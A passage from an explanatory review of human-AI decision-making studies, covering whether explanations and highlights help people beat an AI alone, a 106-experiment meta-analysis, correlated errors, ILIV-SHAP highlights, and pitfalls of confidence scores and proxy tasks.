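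### Earlier studies with a much stronger AI

Before Bansal and colleagues ran their experiments, many studies had found that people became more accurate when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal and colleagues looked at recent examples and found that the AI alone would have done better than the person and AI together. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how far the team moved from the person's performance towards the AI's.

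| Task | Measure | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Accuracy | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% | 61% |
| Income category | Accuracy | 65% | 75% | 73% | 80% |
| Nutrition | Accuracy | 46% | 75% | 74% | 97% |
| Risk of low blood oxygen | AUC | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 80% |
| Loan defaults | Scaled score | 0 | 1 | 0.682 | 68% |
| House prices | Average error | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 | 76% |

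(AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The loan score is scaled so that people alone get 0 and the AI alone gets 1.)

In such studies, almost anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise accuracy. People who are right on only 55% of hotel reviews alone would disagree with many of the AI's correct labels. If a display raises acceptance of all labels by 10 points, then out of 100 reviews they gain about 8.6 correct decisions and lose 1.4, whether or not the display explains anything. Judged by accuracy alone, the ideal display would make people accept every label. Raees and Papangelis call such behaviour mere compliance, even though it improves performance.

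People gain less from agreeing with an AI that is only about as accurate as they are. The person in the first example already accepts 95% of right labels, so agreeing more often can add at most 2.1 correct decisions out of 50, but it can remove up to 4.8. The experiments with reviews could therefore reveal a harm that would have been missed in the earlier ones.

Two of the earlier studies are less clear-cut. Bansal and colleagues think a 2005 study of book recommendations probably achieved complementary performance, but the study didn't compare explanations with a simple baseline such as a confidence score. They also list the first quiz bowl experiment as a case where the AI alone did better than the team. Fok and Weld, who had helped write that list, later counted the experiment as a success. Feng and Boyd-Graber did not report the computer's exact accuracy on the quiz bowl questions, so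 it is hard to say which classification is correct.

In the newer experiments, teams did better than either the person or the AI alone on the reviews and the LSAT questions. Showing people the AI's label and confidence score was enough to achieve this, and adding explanations brought no significant improvement.

### Errors in common

How much a team can gain also depends on whether the person and the AI make mistakes on the same texts. Suppose a person working alone gets 44 of 50 reviews right and the AI gets 42 right, which matches the averages for book reviews. If they have only one error in common, someone who always knew which of them to trust would get 49 right. With five in common, the maximum is 45. When there are only two labels, a shared error is also hard to notice, because the person and the AI have chosen the same wrong label.

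Bansal and colleagues compared the AI's errors with how often unaided people got each item right. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, the AI was right about many items that people often got wrong. The book reviews had few such items, which helps explain why the AI's label and confidence score improved people's accuracy there by only 2.2% in relative terms, compared with 20.1% on the LSAT questions.

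The researchers also say that the AI's errors on book reviews correlated more strongly with people's errors. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that people found most of the AI's errors on those reviews obvious.

With current models, a bigger problem may be that the person and the AI make the same errors. In *ReviewMap* (2026), five people labelled 470 comments from peer reviews of research papers. A panel of leading language models chose the people's most common label for 97.2% of the 352 comments on which all five agreed, but for only 74.6% of the other 118. So about 30 of the panel's roughly 40 mismatches were on comments that the people had disagreed about. A single person checking those labels could easily make the same choice as the panel, and the majority's label is also less certain to be right.

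A second model may not be a good checker either. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, the twelve models that classified film reviews made strongly correlated errors, with an average correlation of 0.90 under the paper's statistical model. The paper attributes part of this to ambiguous reviews, such as sarcastic ones, which all the models tend to misread.

### A meta-analysis of 106 experiments

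The pattern in the older studies holds across a much larger set. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, essentially the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

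| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Individual accuracy on the beer reviews had a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, so a g of −0.23 would mean a loss of about 1.3 points there. That g is an average, and the effect varied very widely between experiments.

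Neither explanations nor confidence scores from the AI made a significant difference to team performance. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because experiments with explanations also differed from those without them in their tasks, participants and models. But the result for explanations matches what Bansal and colleagues found when they randomly assigned people to displays.

Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered much more. In one set of experiments with an AI that was 73% accurate, people classified 81% of bird pictures correctly alone and 90% with its help. On fake hotel reviews, with an equally accurate AI, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with help, which was still below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, people are unlikely to improve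 on the AI when checking simple reviews, because current models are more accurate than the crowdworkers in these studies. Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that people may be worth including even if they don't raise average accuracy, provided they prevent rare but very serious errors.

Feedback that tells people the right answers as they go along may help a person and an AI together beat either alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same set of studies and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. With explanations but no feedback, teams did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.31). With both, teams tended to do better than that partner (g = 0.30), but this estimate rests on only 24 results, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48.

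None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them may be responsible. A positive result in a study with both feedback and explanations also doesn't show that the explanations helped. Participants in the beer and book review experiments got feedback after every decision, and they beat the AI just as clearly without highlights.

### Highlighting what the person lacks

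*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons a person and an AI might do better together than either would alone. They may have different information, as when someone estimating the price of a house has a photograph that the AI can't use, or they may process the same information differently. In text classification, both usually read the same text, which rules out most differences in information.

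Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, offer a way to measure what a piece of information could add. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how reliable every piece of information is and uses it as well as possible. If R is this decision-maker's average payoff and D is the person's own decision, the value of new information V is

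value of V = R(D and V) − R(D)

In the earlier example, the person gets 44 of 50 reviews right, the AI gets 42 right, and they are both wrong on one. They disagree on 12 reviews, and the person is right about seven of them. If the person sees only the AI's label, the best rule is to always keep their own answer, so the label adds nothing. Suppose the AI is highly confident in five of those 12 cases and right in four of the five, while the person is right in six of the other seven. Following the AI only when it is confident then gives 47 right decisions, three more than the person gets alone. Highlights would add something only if they helped with the three reviews that this rule still gets wrong.

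An earlier paper by the same four researchers, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), explains why experimenters should record people's own answers before showing them the AI's. Without those answers, nobody can calculate how well an ideal combination of person and AI would have done.

Real teams can fall far short of that ideal. Guo and colleagues analysed data from an experiment on deepfake videos and found that the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the total value available, while people's own decisions contained about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their decisions contained only about 30%.

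The framework also leads to a new kind of highlight, called ILIV-SHAP. SHAP divides a prediction among the features that produced it. ILIV-SHAP instead divides up what the prediction adds to people's own judgement:

1. The researchers collect decisions from people who work without the AI.
2. They estimate how much the AI's prediction for a given case would help an ideal decision-maker who already has those decisions.
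3. They divide this amount among the features by the same averaging method that SHAP uses.
4. They highlight the features whose share exceeds a threshold.

In the test, 421 people each estimated the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with an AI. They saw six features of each house, but the researchers had disguised two, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y". One AI used all six features, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data so that the two AIs were about equally accurate.

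With the first AI, people's average error fell by 6.9 percentage points when they saw the new highlights together with ordinary SHAP values, by 5.9 points with SHAP values alone, and by 6.0 points with no explanation. The second AI's predictions contained little information that people lacked. With that AI, error fell by 5.3 points when people saw the new highlights, compared with an average of 6.0 points across all displays. The benefit of the highlights therefore seems to depend on the AI providing information that people lack.

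Guo and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept because they built the AI's advantage into it by disguising two features. The experiment used tables of numbers rather than text. In a beer review, a highlight of this kind might mark "diacetyl", a buttery off-flavour that a beginner may not recognise as a fault, and leave "lovely" unmarked. *ComplLLM* applies a similar idea to text, using hints that improved judgements of toxic chatbot replies.

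### Comparing study designs

Experiments on highlights have asked quite different questions, which accounts for some of their apparent disagreements.

| Experiment | What the comparison group saw | Share of AI outputs that were wrong | What people had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, reviews | Label and confidence score | 16% | Choose a label |
| Schmidt and Biessmann, film reviews without a visible label | Text only | About 13% | Choose a label |
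| Carton and colleagues, comments | Label | 62.5% | Choose one of four bands |
| González and colleagues, spoken answers | Answer and confidence score | 50% | Accept or reject |
| Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, contracts | Label and confidence score | About 10% | Choose a label |
| González, Rogers and Søgaard, reading questions | No highlights | Not relevant | Guess the model's answer |

The comparison group matters because highlights can help just by revealing the AI's prediction, as they did with the film reviews in Schmidt and Biessmann's study. In another of their experiments, Cohen and colleagues showed people the AI's prediction first and its explanation afterward, to separate the effects of the two. The prediction made people more accurate, but adding the explanation only made them more confident.

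A confidence score can also be a weak baseline. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, tested eleven open-weight language models on five classification tasks. They measured the chance that a right label has a higher confidence score than a wrong one, which would be 0.5 for random scores. It was 0.74 to 0.77 for scores calculated from the model's probabilities for the words of each label, but only 0.57 to 0.66 for scores the model stated or scores based on how often it repeated an answer. Highlights would look better compared with these weaker scores without being any more useful.

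A model can be perfectly calibrated and still give people no reason to check one label before another, as when it is right 84% of the time and reports "84%" for every label. Cook and Song found a milder version of this problem with confidence stated on a five-step verbal scale, which was the best calibrated overall but significantly worse at separating right labels from wrong ones.

Experimenters face a trade-off in choosing what share of the AI's outputs are wrong. If half are wrong, they can estimate precisely how often people accept errors, but the overall accuracy is a poor guide to results with a system that is wrong one time in fifty. Using fewer errors is more realistic, but the estimate may then rest on very few decisions, as in the contract study. Reporting p and q separately lets readers put their own value of a into the formula and get an approximate result.

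Guessing the model's answer is a proxy task, meaning that it stands in for the decision that matters. Bansal and colleagues warn that such tasks can give misleading results, and for two labels the formula shows why. The score for guessing the model's label is

a·p + (1 − a)·q

where p and q are now the shares of right and wrong labels that people guess correctly. Reproducing a wrong label counts as a success here and as a failure in team accuracy. Suppose highlights raise p from 95% to 99% and q from 40% to 90%, with an AI that is 84% accurate. The proxy score rises from 86% to 98%, while the accuracy of a team that adopted those labels would fall from 89% to 85%.
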